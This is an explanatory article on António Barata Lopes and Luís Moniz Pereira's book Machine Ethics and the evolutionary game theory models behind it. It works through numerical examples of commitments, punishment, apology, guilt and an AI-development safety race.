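# António Barata Lopes and Luís Moniz Pereira on evolutionary game theory and emergent cooperation

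## The authors, their book and the game theory behind it

Luís Moniz Pereira, a Portuguese computer scientist, and António Barata Lopes, a philosophy teacher and novelist, wrote *Machine Ethics* (2020), a book about how moral behaviour could arise among self-interested agents and what that implies for designing artificial ones. The book is based on evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread or die out in a population whose members tend to copy those who do better. A strategy is a fixed rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation of a game. A long-standing puzzle in the field is why an agent would give something up to help another when it could accept help and give nothing. Pereira, The Anh Han of Teesside University and other colleagues have built computer models in which promises, apologies and guilt help agents cooperate, and the book presents their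 results to general readers.

### The collaboration

Pereira is an emeritus professor at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa whose research ranges from logic programming to cognitive science and evolutionary game theory. In 1984 he became the founding president of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Lopes has degrees in philosophy, teaches it at a secondary school in Almada and has published two novels. He also helped with an earlier book by Pereira, *A Máquina Iluminada* (2016).

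*Machine Ethics* came out in 2020 in Portuguese (as *Máquinas Éticas*, from NOVA.FCT Editorial) and in English (from Springer). Its format imitates a Platonic dialogue. In the preface, Pereira and Lopes explain how they divided the work. Pereira gave Lopes the digital collection of his writings and left him free to choose and arrange the contents. They planned for Lopes to ask the questions and to draw the answers from Pereira's existing work, but this division blurred over three years of conversation. The technical content and the whole conceptual treatment of AI remained Pereira's. The questions, the philosophical and social reflections and the speculation about the future are joint work. Lopes co-wrote none of the publications that the preface lists as sources. The models are therefore the work of Pereira and his scientific colleagues, while Lopes helped to select, frame and interpret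 them.

White (2020), a philosopher at the University of Twente, reviewed the book and was surprised at how little it contains about the computer programs, given the decades of modelling behind it. He has a point, since Chapter 17 presents most of the results in words, with one payoff table and hardly any other numbers. Readers who want the models' assumptions have to consult the technical papers.

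That chapter also became a journal article, *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021), in which Pereira, Han and Lopes kept the chapter's title almost unchanged, along with its payoff table and much of its order. They added sections on guilt and on counterfactual thinking, which the book treats in other chapters, and one on the race to develop AI. The article is an overview, and they state that it contains no new results. Much of chapter 17 had itself appeared earlier, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, a 2018 handbook chapter by Han and Pereira that has the same table and many of the same sentences. The three texts present one line of research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

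### The thesis and the two realms

Pereira and Lopes argue in their opening chapter that a person alone on an island has no need of morality. A population does need it, because its members gain from cooperating, but each can gain more by letting others do the work. They regard moral rules as mechanisms that deal with this problem. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, his synopsis of the book, Pereira describes them as instruments that societies adopt "in order to flourish over generations". In the models' terms, a moral rule is a strategy that survived competition with other strategies because it helped groups to last. If moral rules are mechanisms, engineers who understand them may be able to build them into machines.

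The research behind the thesis falls into two realms, which Pereira (2019) calls the individual and the collective in *On Morals for Machines and The Machinery of Morals*, the slides of a public lecture. In the individual realm, he asks how a single agent can work out what is permissible. He models this with logic programs, which are sets of facts and rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Pereira and Lopes describe one that controls a robot trying to save a princess in a computer game. The robot displays its reasoning in a thought balloon, and the user can give it new moral rules, some of which override old rules that conflict with them.

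In the collective realm, researchers use evolutionary game theory to study how cooperation takes hold across a whole population. The agents there are much simpler. Most of them don't deliberate; each carries a strategy, and the mix of strategies in the population evolves. The models of promises, apology and guilt all belong to this realm. The realms meet at some points. For example, recognising another agent's intentions is an individual ability, but the advantage it brings depends on what everyone else is doing.

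### The prisoner's dilemma

The only table in chapter 17 shows the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory. The police hold two prisoners on suspicion of the same crime, and each can confess or stay silent. Each prisoner's sentence depends on what both of them do.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 6 years each | A 10 years, B 2 years |
| **A confesses** | A 2 years, B 10 years | 8 years each |

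If B stays silent, A serves six years by staying silent and two by confessing. If B confesses, A serves ten years by staying silent and eight by confessing. A therefore does better by confessing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both confess and serve eight years each, although they would have served only six each if both had stayed silent.

Pereira and colleagues attribute this outcome to the prisoners' uncertainty and their inability to communicate. The table shows that even a prisoner who knew for certain that the other would stay silent would do better by confessing, so talk alone changes nothing. It helps only if it alters the payoffs, for instance by adding a penalty for breaking a promise, which is the idea behind the commitment models.

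In the story, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The story meets this condition if years in prison count as negative payoffs, since the table then gives T = −2, R = −6, P = −8 and S = −10.

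For their calculations the modellers often prefer a version with only two numbers, the donation game, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, use to make their conditions readable. To cooperate is to pay a cost c that gives the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. To defect is to refuse. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are these, with the values for b = 3 and c = 1 in brackets:

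| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
| **Defect** | b (3) | 0 (0) |

A defector is better off by exactly c, whatever the partner does. In the prison table the gain varies (confessing saves four years in one case and two in the other), but the dilemma is the same. With b and c, one can ask precise questions, such as how much payoff players can give up to arrange a promise before the promise stops being worthwhile.

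### From two players to a population

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become common in a population, without assuming, as ordinary game theory does, that players choose rationally. In the simplest case the population is well-mixed, meaning that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, and an agent's success is the average payoff it earns from these meetings.

Next comes copying. Now and then an agent A compares its payoff, fA, with the payoff fB of another agent B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

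p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(fB − fA))).

The number β sets how strongly the difference in payoff counts. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, set it to 1, partly because behavioural experiments with people suggest values in that range. If A earns 1 and B earns 3, then A copies B with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. B copies A with probability 0.12, so a worse strategy sometimes spreads by chance. Agents with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, as do all agents when β = 0. At high values of β, an agent almost always copies a better earner and almost never copies a worse one.

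Pereira and Lopes mention that the same process can also be read as reproduction, where successful agents leave more offspring and random deaths keep the population size fixed. The strategies that spread can therefore stand for genes or customs. In both readings, a strategy spreads because individuals who use it do better than other individuals. An agent copies whoever earns more, even if this makes the population as a whole poorer.

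In the donation game, the population becomes poorer. Suppose there are 101 agents, with benefit b = 3, cost c = 1 and selection strength β = 1. A defector always earns 1.03 more than a cooperator, whatever the mix of the two. It saves the cost of 1, and it gains another 0.03 because a cooperator cannot meet itself and so has one fewer cooperator to benefit from. A cooperator that compares its payoff with a defector's switches with probability 0.74, while a defector that compares its payoff with a cooperator's switches with probability 0.26. Defection spreads, and the average payoff falls from 2 under full cooperation towards 0.

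Copying alone eventually stops, because once all the agents share one strategy there is nothing else to copy. The modellers therefore add mutation, a small chance that an agent switches at random to another strategy. When mutations are rare, each new strategy either vanishes or takes over the whole population before the next one appears, so the population has a single strategy nearly all the time and occasionally switches to another. For each pair of strategies, the modellers can calculate how likely a lone newcomer is to take over. From these probabilities they can calculate the stationary distribution, which is the share of time that the population spends in each strategy over the long run. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) uses the same procedure and cites evidence that the rare-mutation approximation still holds when mutations are somewhat more frequent.

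In the population of 101 agents, a lone defector among 100 cooperators takes over with a probability of about 0.64. When it fails, this is mainly because it switches back to cooperating in the first few steps. A lone cooperator among 100 defectors takes over with a probability below one in 10⁴⁴, so the population spends practically all its time defecting.

When Han and colleagues find that a population spends most of its time with a certain strategy, they do not mean that the strategy has won for good. In their model, the population keeps cycling from cooperation to defection and back. They also note that cooperation needs some mechanism beyond the bare game if it is to evolve. Earlier researchers had found several, including reputation, kinship and repeated meetings.

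### Repeated play and larger groups

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for several rounds, and a strategy can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The most famous strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Han and Pereira recall that it won both computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

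Ten rounds of the donation game, again with b = 3 and c = 1, show why tit-for-tat does well. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. A player who always defects earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Of these two strategies, tit-for-tat therefore earns more against a tit-for-tat partner. A third strategy, which plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, would earn 21 from the same partner, so the outcome depends a good deal on which strategies a modeller includes in the population.

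Tit-for-tat's vulnerability to mistakes is a more practical weakness. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Their average payoff drops from 2 a round to 1. The models of apology start from this problem.

Repeated play requires one more condition, which Cimpeanu and colleagues state as 2R > T + S: steady cooperation must yield more than taking turns at exploitation. The donation game always meets it. The prison table illustrates a single encounter well, but Pereira and Lopes carry it over into repeated play, which it illustrates poorly because it just fails this condition. Two prisoners who took turns betraying each other would each serve two years in one round and ten in the other, for a total of twelve, the same as for two rounds of silence.

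Many of the cases that interest the authors, such as health systems or international agreements, involve more than two parties. The standard model for these is the public goods game. Each member of a group decides whether to contribute, a fixed factor multiplies the total, and everyone receives an equal share, including those who gave nothing. Suppose five players have one unit each and the factor is 3. If all five contribute, each gets back 3 and so gains 2. If one player keeps their unit, the multiplied total is 12 and each share is 2.4, so the four contributors gain 1.4 each and the fifth player gains 2.4. Each unit contributed returns only 0.6 to the person who gave it, so every player has a reason not to contribute, but if nobody contributes, nobody gains anything.

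The player who holds back is a free-rider, an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. Pereira and colleagues treat controlling free-riders as the central difficulty in the evolution of cooperation, and it is harder in groups. In a repeated two-player game, a player who meets a defector can refuse to cooperate next time, which hurts only the defector. In the group of five, a contributor who withdraws in protest lowers the free-rider's payoff by 0.6, but also lowers the payoff of each of the three other contributors by the same amount. One way to avoid this is to agree on terms before the game starts.

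## Agreements made before cooperating

Whether an agreement helps depends on the cost of arranging it and the penalty for breaking it. Han and colleagues included both in the basic commitment model of *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, which uses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two players. Before the game, a player can propose that both cooperate, and pays a set-up cost, ε, to make the offer credible. A partner who accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation, δ. If the partner refuses, the two don't play and both earn nothing.

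### The basic model

The population contains five strategies:

- A proposer offers an agreement, cooperates if the partner accepts and otherwise refuses to play.
- An unconditional cooperator accepts any agreement and always cooperates, but never proposes.
- A defector refuses all agreements and defects whenever it plays.
- A fake committer accepts agreements and then defects.
- A commitment free-rider cooperates if someone else proposes an agreement, and defects otherwise.

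In the main example, b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Commitment free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Commitment free-rider** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

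When two proposers meet, only one pays for the agreement, so each pays 0.125 on average and nets 0.875. A fake committer gains 2 from a proposer's cooperation and then pays 4 in compensation, so it ends up at −2. The proposer loses 1 by cooperating and 0.25 on setting up the agreement, but it receives the 4 and ends up at 2.75.

To compare two strategies, Han and colleagues add up what each earns against itself and against its rival. In a large population, the strategy with the higher sum is more likely to replace the other than to be replaced by it. Proposers beat defectors by 0.875 to 0, fake committers by 3.625 to −2 and commitment free-riders by 1.625 to 1. They lose to unconditional cooperators by 1.625 to 2, because cooperators benefit from the agreements without paying for them. Defectors, fake committers and free-riders then tend to replace cooperators, and proposers tend to replace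 all three. Despite this cycle, the population consists of proposers most of the time.

The same calculations give two general conditions for proposers to succeed. Against commitment free-riders, the set-up cost ε must stay below 2(b − c)/3, which is 0.67 in the example. Against fake committers, the compensation must exceed c + 3ε/4, which is about 1.19. If ε is above its limit, commitment free-riders take over. They cooperate only when someone else proposes an agreement, so cooperation collapses. Proposers can largely avoid this by asking their partners to share the set-up cost. The limit on ε then triples to 2(b − c), and the compensation needs to exceed only c + ε/4.

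### How much compensation is enough

Pereira and colleagues stress that raising compensation brings no further gain once it roughly equals the set-up cost plus the benefit of cooperation. This is because proposers receive compensation only from fake committers. Once it is high enough to keep fake committers from displacing proposers, the remaining threats are unconditional cooperators and commitment free-riders. Both keep their agreements and never owe compensation, so raising it does not hold them back, but lowering the set-up cost would.

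The ceiling is lower than the 2021 review states. In the original paper, Han and colleagues give it as roughly the set-up cost plus the *cost* of cooperation, which is 1.25 in the example, while the review's version gives 2.25. If the benefit b were 10 instead of 2, the original figure would still be 1.25, but the review's would be 10.25. The original version fits the incentives better because a player who breaks an agreement saves c regardless of b, so the compensation has to outweigh c.

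Pereira and colleagues also warn that excessive penalties could make cooperators unwilling to pay for agreements. The 2013 model does not have this effect because its players never break an agreement by accident and the cost of arranging one (ε) does not depend on the compensation (δ). Setting a very high compensation in that model is therefore unnecessary but harmless.

A society with weak courts has a reason to set compensation well above the ceiling, which would be superfluous if enforcement were reliable. If a fake committer has to pay only with probability p, the expected compensation is p × δ, and Han and colleagues note that this product must meet the condition. With δ = 4, proposers can succeed as long as cheats pay about 30% of the time, but with δ = 1.25, cheats would have to pay 95% of the time.

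### Reading intentions instead

Agreements are wasteful when people already know what to expect of each other. Close friends seldom draw up contracts, and asking for one can suggest distrust. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) added a strategy that first predicts whether the partner intends to cooperate and gives the prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the agent cooperates with an expected cooperator and defects against an expected defector. Otherwise it proposes an agreement.

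In one of their cases, the threshold is 0.28 and the chance that a prediction is correct equals the agent's confidence in it. All levels of confidence are equally likely, so the agent skips the agreement in 72% of encounters, and its prediction is right in 64% of those. An intermediate threshold works best, because agents with a very low threshold trust poor predictions and get exploited, while those with a very high threshold lose payoff by making agreements they did not need.

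Intention recognition helps most where plain agreements do worst, when arranging them greatly reduces payoffs or compensation is hard to enforce. It helps partly by limiting commitment free-riders, who depend on others to propose agreements. An agent that correctly expects a free-rider to defect will defect too and propose nothing, so the free-rider has no agreement to benefit from. Agents do quite well without any agreements if their predictions are accurate enough, but commitment free-riders take over if predictions are too inaccurate, even at the best threshold. Han and colleagues fix the accuracy in advance, however, so defectors in the model cannot get better at hiding their intentions, as real defectors might once many people could predict their behaviour.

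Commitment free-riders do harm, but they can also help cooperation evolve. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* models a population in which several strategies coexist. In this model, proposers who don't know beforehand who will accept an agreement need these free-riders to help isolate defectors, while proposers who do know can establish themselves alone.

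### Punishing afterwards

Players can also punish defectors afterwards instead of making agreements in advance. A punisher accepts a cost to inflict a larger loss on the defector. When Han and colleagues compared the two approaches at a very low cost of about 0.05, punishers had to inflict a loss of about 14 to achieve as much cooperation as agreements did. At higher costs punishment does better, because it also affects commitment free-riders, who never owe compensation.

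Another weakness of punishment is that defectors can use it too. In experiments in many countries, some people who contributed little punished those who contributed more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. An agreement offers some protection because only those who accept it and then break it face a penalty. Han (2016) tested this in *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments* with 10,000 randomly drawn combinations of benefits and costs. Cooperation averaged 8% when agents could only punish, 41% when they could only make agreements and 65% when they could do both.

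The strategy that gained most from having both options was to cooperate and punish defectors without proposing agreements. Suppose that b = 4 and c = 1, and that punishing takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. A lone cooperative punisher among antisocial punishers loses 1 by cooperating, 3 by being punished and 1 by punishing in return, for a total of −5, while the others earn 0 from each other. Cooperative punishers therefore can't spread when they are rare. Once common, they would be safe, because they would earn 3 from each other and a lone antisocial punisher among them would earn 0.

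Proposers make it possible for cooperative punishers to replace antisocial punishers. Antisocial punishers refuse proposers' agreements, so no game takes place and proposers lose nothing to them. Among themselves, proposers earn 2.5 each if an agreement costs 1, so they can take over. Cooperative punishers then displace the proposers, because they accept agreements without paying for them. In Han's main example, the population consists of cooperative punishers 66% of the time and proposers only 12% of the time.

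This route generously assumes that refusing an agreement ends the encounter. Outside the model, an antisocial punisher could still attack someone who had shunned it. Han also rules out punishment once an agreement is in place, so a fake committer that has to pay compensation cannot retaliate, though he acknowledges that such conflicts could occur.

A single agent can also use both punishment and commitment. Han and Lenaerts's *The efficient interaction of costly punishment and commitment* studies how the two can work together. Pereira and colleagues report that a simple random mix produces more cooperation than either alone, especially when agreements take few resources to arrange.

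### Agreements in groups

In a group, one person's refusal to commit can end a project that all the others want. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014) compared two ways for proposers to respond in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* With avoidance, they call off the public goods game unless everyone commits. With restriction, they go ahead but pay extra to limit what those who refused can get from it. Countries do something similar when they restrict trade with those that stay out of an environmental treaty.

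In the earlier public goods game with five players and a factor of 3, if four are proposers and the fifth refuses to commit, everyone gets 0 under avoidance. Without any restriction, the four would gain 1.4 each, before the cost of the agreement. If they limit the fifth player to a quarter of a full share, the total of 12 divides into four shares of 2.82 and one of 0.71. Each proposer then gains about 1.51 if the four split an agreement cost of 0.25 and a restriction cost of 1.

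Restriction looks clearly better here, but it must also work where proposers are rare. A lone proposer among four who refuse would bear both costs and lose 0.75, whereas avoidance would leave it at 0. Han and colleagues derive a condition that takes into account all possible mixes of the two types. At the costs in this example, the two strategies break even when those who refuse keep almost exactly a quarter of a share. If they keep more, avoidance is more successful. If the cost of restriction is too high, avoidance does better than even complete exclusion.

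Restriction becomes more advantageous relative to avoidance as groups grow, because more proposers can share its cost and avoidance fails more often, since a single refusal is enough to stop the game. If one person in ten refuses to commit, about 59% of randomly formed groups of five will have no one who refuses, compared with only 12% of groups of twenty.

### Who makes the cheats pay?

In all these models, the rules of the game force fake committers to pay the compensation they owe. This is a large assumption, since someone could also break a promise to pay compensation. Han and colleagues make it explicit in the group model, where they assume that an institution enforces the payment.

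The experiments Lopes and Pereira cite suggest that agreements depend heavily on enforcement. In one, group members could discuss and agree on contributions before playing. They contributed a lot when the agreement was binding, but many defected when it was not. In another, people who committed had to pay a deposit, which was returned only if they contributed. This worked when the deposit was large enough. A deposit avoids the need to collect money from a cheat, though someone trustworthy still has to hold it.

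In *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions*, Han, Pereira and colleagues added a third party to the model. Players can seek commitments from one another and decide whether to take part based on how many commit, or they can leave this work to the third party, which leads to much higher levels of cooperation. Pereira and colleagues explain that central arrangements spread the costs beyond the individuals who take the initiative, and that they need stricter conditions on how many members take part before an agreement goes ahead.

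A central body answers the objection only in part. It can settle who pays for the agreement, the problem that allowed commitment free-riders to prosper, but this doesn't explain why anyone obeys the body or why it acts honestly. Han and colleagues describe the third party as "beneficent or non-costly", so it has no interests of its own that could lead it to favour some members or keep the money. In practice, members would also have to fund it, and each would prefer that the others did, which is another public goods game.

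Researchers were still working on both sides of this problem in 2025. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, which Han co-wrote, examines incentives from an institution, and *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) examines commitment between players who can opt out of the game.

### A race between AI developers

In the games so far, more cooperation was clearly better. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), which Pereira co-wrote, applies agreements to a case where the best behaviour depends on a risk that nobody can measure in advance. Two developers race for a large prize, such as market dominance. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and works faster. A developer that skips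 them may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

In their main example, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds of safe work, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. The small costs and earnings of each round hardly matter next to the prize. Two safe developers share the prize and earn 50 each per round. If the risk of disaster is 60%, two unsafe developers would earn 75 each per round because they finish sooner, but they keep it only 40% of the time, so they average 30. If only one developer is unsafe, it averages 60 and its safe rival gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 60, 50, 30 and 0.

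At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers average 60, so both do better without precautions. At this speed, individual and joint interests conflict only for risks between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, safe work prevails without any intervention. A regulator who penalised all unsafe work could resolve the dilemma in the middle range, but might also suppress unsafe work that benefits both developers when the risk is low. Early in a technology's development, the regulator would rarely know which case applied.

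Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement. Only those who sign and then work unsafely face a penalty, which slows them down. The partner can impose the penalty, which also slows the partner somewhat, or an outside institution can impose it. If a developer declines to sign, a partner that was willing to sign skips its own precautions too.

Because developers choose whether to sign, no one has to estimate the risk to tell the cases apart. Two developers that sign and keep their word earn 50 each. If at least one declines, both work unsafely and average 30 at a risk of 60%, or 60 at a risk of 20%. Signing therefore spreads at the higher risk, and declining spreads at the lower. In the simulations, this arrangement avoided over-regulation at low risk and reduced unsafe work in the dilemma range. However, when the penalty was weak relative to what the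 punisher lost by imposing it, some developers signed and then cheated. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) presents the result as an alternative to both over-regulation and leaving developers alone.

The conclusion that unsafe work can be collectively best depends on whose payoffs are counted. Han and colleagues count only the developers' payoffs, and in their model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. By this measure, skipping precautions is collectively better at any risk of disaster up to one in three. If a disaster also harmed the public, fewer risks would be worth taking, and developers that declined to sign would be free to impose the remaining danger on everyone else.

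Enforcement also remains a problem. Han and colleagues compare their proposal with the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers would promise in advance to share very large profits with society. They argue that the clause would need substantial new legal infrastructure, whereas ordinary contracts could enforce safety agreements. But a contract helps only if someone can detect that a developer has skipped precautions and a court or regulator can slow that developer down before it wins the race. In the model, partners and institutions can do both, and Han and colleagues leave the institution's costs to future work.

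## Apology and guilt in repeated games

In the basic commitment model, an agreement between two players covers a single game, and nobody breaks one by accident. In longer relationships, players make mistakes, and an agreement that ends at the first mistake may not last long enough to be worth arranging. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, applied the model to the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how agents should respond when a partner defects, possibly by mistake.

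### Mistakes and revenge

Their population has 100 agents. After each round the game continues with probability 0.9, so an encounter lasts ten rounds on average. As in the basic model's main example, b = 2, c = 1, the set-up cost is 0.25 and compensation is 4. But here one agreement covers the whole encounter, and that agreement ends at the first defection.

Agents sometimes defect when they intend to cooperate, or the reverse. If each agent has a 1% chance of error per round, two well-meaning agents have an 82% chance of getting through ten rounds without a mistake. At 10%, the chance is only 12%, so most agreements of that length break down by accident.

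Once an agreement has ended, an agent may always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or do the opposite of what its partner last did. In some versions it can also stop playing. The most successful agents proposed an agreement, cooperated while it lasted and defected in every round after it broke, a response Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call revenge. Revenge did better than stopping play and usually better than tit-for-tat, although tit-for-tat was the leading strategy at low error rates when agents could not make agreements.

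Revenge does better than leaving because of the payoffs. An agent that stops playing earns 0 from then on. One that stays and defects also earns 0 from a defector, but it earns 2 whenever its partner cooperates, by choice or by mistake. Revenge also made the population more cooperative, because it increased the penalty for breaking an agreement. Cooperation reached about 60%, the highest level among the arrangements compared, when agents could keep playing after both refusals and breaches. The drawback of revenge is that two well-meaning agents lose all their remaining rounds of cooperation after one accident.

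### What makes an apology sincere

Apology can save those rounds. In the extended model, an agent that has defected can apologize by paying its partner a fixed sum. If the partner receives the payment, it forgives the defection and the agreement continues. A free apology amounts to forgiving everyone, which helps only when the benefit of cooperation is high relative to its cost.

An apology with little compensation is worse, because fake committers can profit by defecting in every round and apologising each time. Suppose a fake committer earns 2 by defecting against an honest partner and gives back 0.5 as an apology. It nets 1.5 a round, more than the 1 it would earn by cooperating, while the partner loses 0.5 a round and keeps forgiving. If it had to give back 1.5, it would net only 0.5 and would do better to cooperate.

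The threshold is again the cost of cooperation, c, which is what a defector saves. For fake committers, which accept agreements but never propose them, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues derive the same slightly higher threshold as for compensation in the one-shot game, c + 3ε/4. That formula counts the whole set-up cost, ε, against a single round. Spreading the cost over ten rounds lowers the threshold from 1.19 to about 1.02.

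In the simulations, fake committers took over when apologies cost less than c, and cooperation fell below the level reached with revenge alone. Under revenge, a fake committer can exploit its partner once, but then owes 4 and faces defection for the rest of the game. A low-cost apology lets it avoid both penalties. In these models, an apology is sincere if it costs enough that only agents who mean to cooperate afterwards gain from making it.

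Agents that apologised and forgave were most successful when an apology cost more than cooperating (1) but less than the compensation for a breach (4). At the 10% error rate, they remained the most common up to an apology cost of about 7, presumably because apologising also preserves future cooperation. At higher costs, revenge was again the better choice.

In this model, apology depends on the agreement. Pereira and colleagues note in their 2021 review that agents without a commitment seldom apologise, especially when it is costly, because the offender bears the cost. Without an agreement, an offender that stays silent keeps its gain and owes nothing. Under an agreement, the offender must choose between, for example, paying 2 to continue and paying 4 and facing revenge. The agreement also defines what counts as an offence. Between tit-for-tat players, a defection may be a wrong or a response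 to one, but if two agents have promised to cooperate in every round, both know that any defection breaks the promise.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let each agent choose how much to offer in apology and how much to demand before forgiving. Agents that demanded more than they offered always did badly. Successful agents settled on offers in the same range as before and converged more tightly on particular values when mistakes were frequent. Apology mattered less when the benefit of cooperation barely exceeded its cost.

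Laboratory experiments they cite also found that people forgive a costly apology more readily. The agents in the main model forgive automatically once they are paid, but real recipients may not. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied agents run by large language models and found that paying compensation with an apology did not reliably lead to cooperation in the next round, which also depended on how the recipient responded.

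### A cost for feeling guilty

An agent in the apology model pays because its strategy requires it, and the model doesn't represent guilt. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a counter, g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it considers wrong. When g reaches the agent's threshold, G, the agent can pay a guilt cost, γ, to lower the counter by 1. An agent with G = 0 feels guilty after its first wrong, and one with an infinite threshold never does. The partner receives none of the payment, so it is closer to penance than compensation.

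Two kinds of guilt-prone agent matter most. A reformer defects in the first round, loses γ from its payoff and cooperates from then on. A repeat offender keeps defecting and loses γ each time.

The reformer begins by defecting against everyone it meets because the model has no accidental defections. A guilt-prone agent that always cooperated would therefore never feel guilty and would behave exactly like an ordinary cooperator. The biologist Robert Trivers, whose work Pereira and colleagues draw on, had suggested that guilt evolved because it makes defection less attractive. Their model tests only part of this idea, since guilt can stop a reformer from defecting again but the prospect of guilt never prevents the first defection.

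In the first version of the model, agents feel guilty whenever they defect, whatever their partners do. With b = 2, c = 1, ten rounds and a guilt penalty of γ = 1.5, a reformer and an unemotional defector both defect in the first round. The reformer loses 1.5 to guilt and then cooperates nine times without return, ending at −10.5, while the defector collects 18. Two reformers would earn 7.5 each, which is too little to offset that loss. Adding up what each strategy earns against itself and against its rival, as in the commitment models, gives −3 for reformers and 18 for defectors. Defectors dominated this version at every value of γ, since reformers total only 0 even when γ = 0.

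In the second version, an agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt after defecting. Pereira and colleagues appeal to common sense, arguing that guilt about harming someone is reasonable only if that person is not trying to harm you, as an enemy in war would be. A reformer that meets an unemotional defector now feels no guilt and keeps defecting, so both earn 0. The totals become 7.5 for reformers and 0 for defectors.

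With Ω rounds, reformers beat both unemotional defectors and repeat offenders in pairwise comparison if

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c),

which in the example means a guilt cost between 1 and 9. If guilt is too cheap, repeat offenders can afford to pay for it in every round and go on exploiting reformers. If it is too expensive, it outweighs the gains from the nine rounds of cooperation that follow.

Reformers were actually the most common strategy in a much narrower range, roughly 1 to 1.5 when b was twice c and 1 to 5 when it was four times c. The formula leaves out unconditional cooperators, who can replace reformers and then be exploited by defectors. A higher threshold G narrows the range further, because agents that offend several times before feeling guilty have fewer rounds left to cooperate.

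### The cost of checking on the partner

Guilt that depends on the partner requires some way of knowing whether the partner feels guilty too. The 2017 model provides this information for free. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, the journal version of their 2023 preprint on social and non-social guilt, charge an extra cost, γs, for signalling guilt or observing it in others. An agent with non-social guilt avoids this cost, but feels guilty even towards a shameless defector. All six of their strategies now compete in one population:

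- An unconditional cooperator (C) always cooperates.
- An unemotional defector (D) always defects and never feels guilty.
- A non-social repeat offender (DGDN) feels guilty whatever its partner is like, but keeps defecting.
- A non-social reformer (DGCN) defects once, feels guilty whatever its partner is like and then cooperates.
- A social repeat offender (DGDS) feels guilty only towards partners who can feel guilty too, and keeps defecting.
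- A social reformer (DGCS) defects once and starts cooperating only if it feels guilty, which it does under the same condition.

The table gives the conditions for social reformers to beat each rival in pairwise comparison, and the result for b = 2, c = 1, Ω = 10, γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1.

| Rival | Social reformers win if | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional defector | γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c) | Win (2.6 < 9) |
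| Social repeat offender | γ + γs > c | Win (1.6 > 1) |
| Non-social repeat offender | (Ω − 1)γ − γs > (Ω − 1)c | Win (13.4 > 9) |
| Unconditional cooperator | γ + γs < c | Lose (1.6 > 1) |
| Non-social reformer | Never, if γs is above 0 | Lose |

When two social reformers play each other, each loses 1.5 to guilt and 0.1 to checking, then gains 9 from nine rounds of cooperation, for a total of 7.4. Against an unemotional defector, a social reformer feels no guilt but loses 0.1 to checking in each of the ten rounds, so it ends with −1 and the defector with 0. Summed over both matchups, social reformers therefore win by 6.4 to 0.

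If γs rises to 1, two social reformers who meet still earn 6.5 each, but a reformer who meets a defector loses 10. The reformer's total from the two encounters is −3.5, so defectors win. Reformers already lose their advantage at a γs of about 0.68. Checking on a partner must reduce an agent's payoff only slightly, because agents have to check most often on partners from whom they gain nothing.

Even when the checking cost γs is low, social guilt does not last permanently in a well-mixed population. Non-social reformers can replace social ones because they save γs. Defectors then exploit the non-social reformers, and social reformers can displace the defectors. Unconditional cooperators can also replace social reformers, which gives defection a second way to return. Any guilt cost that lets social reformers beat unconditional cooperators opens another route by preventing them from beating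 social repeat offenders, because the two conditions are exact opposites.

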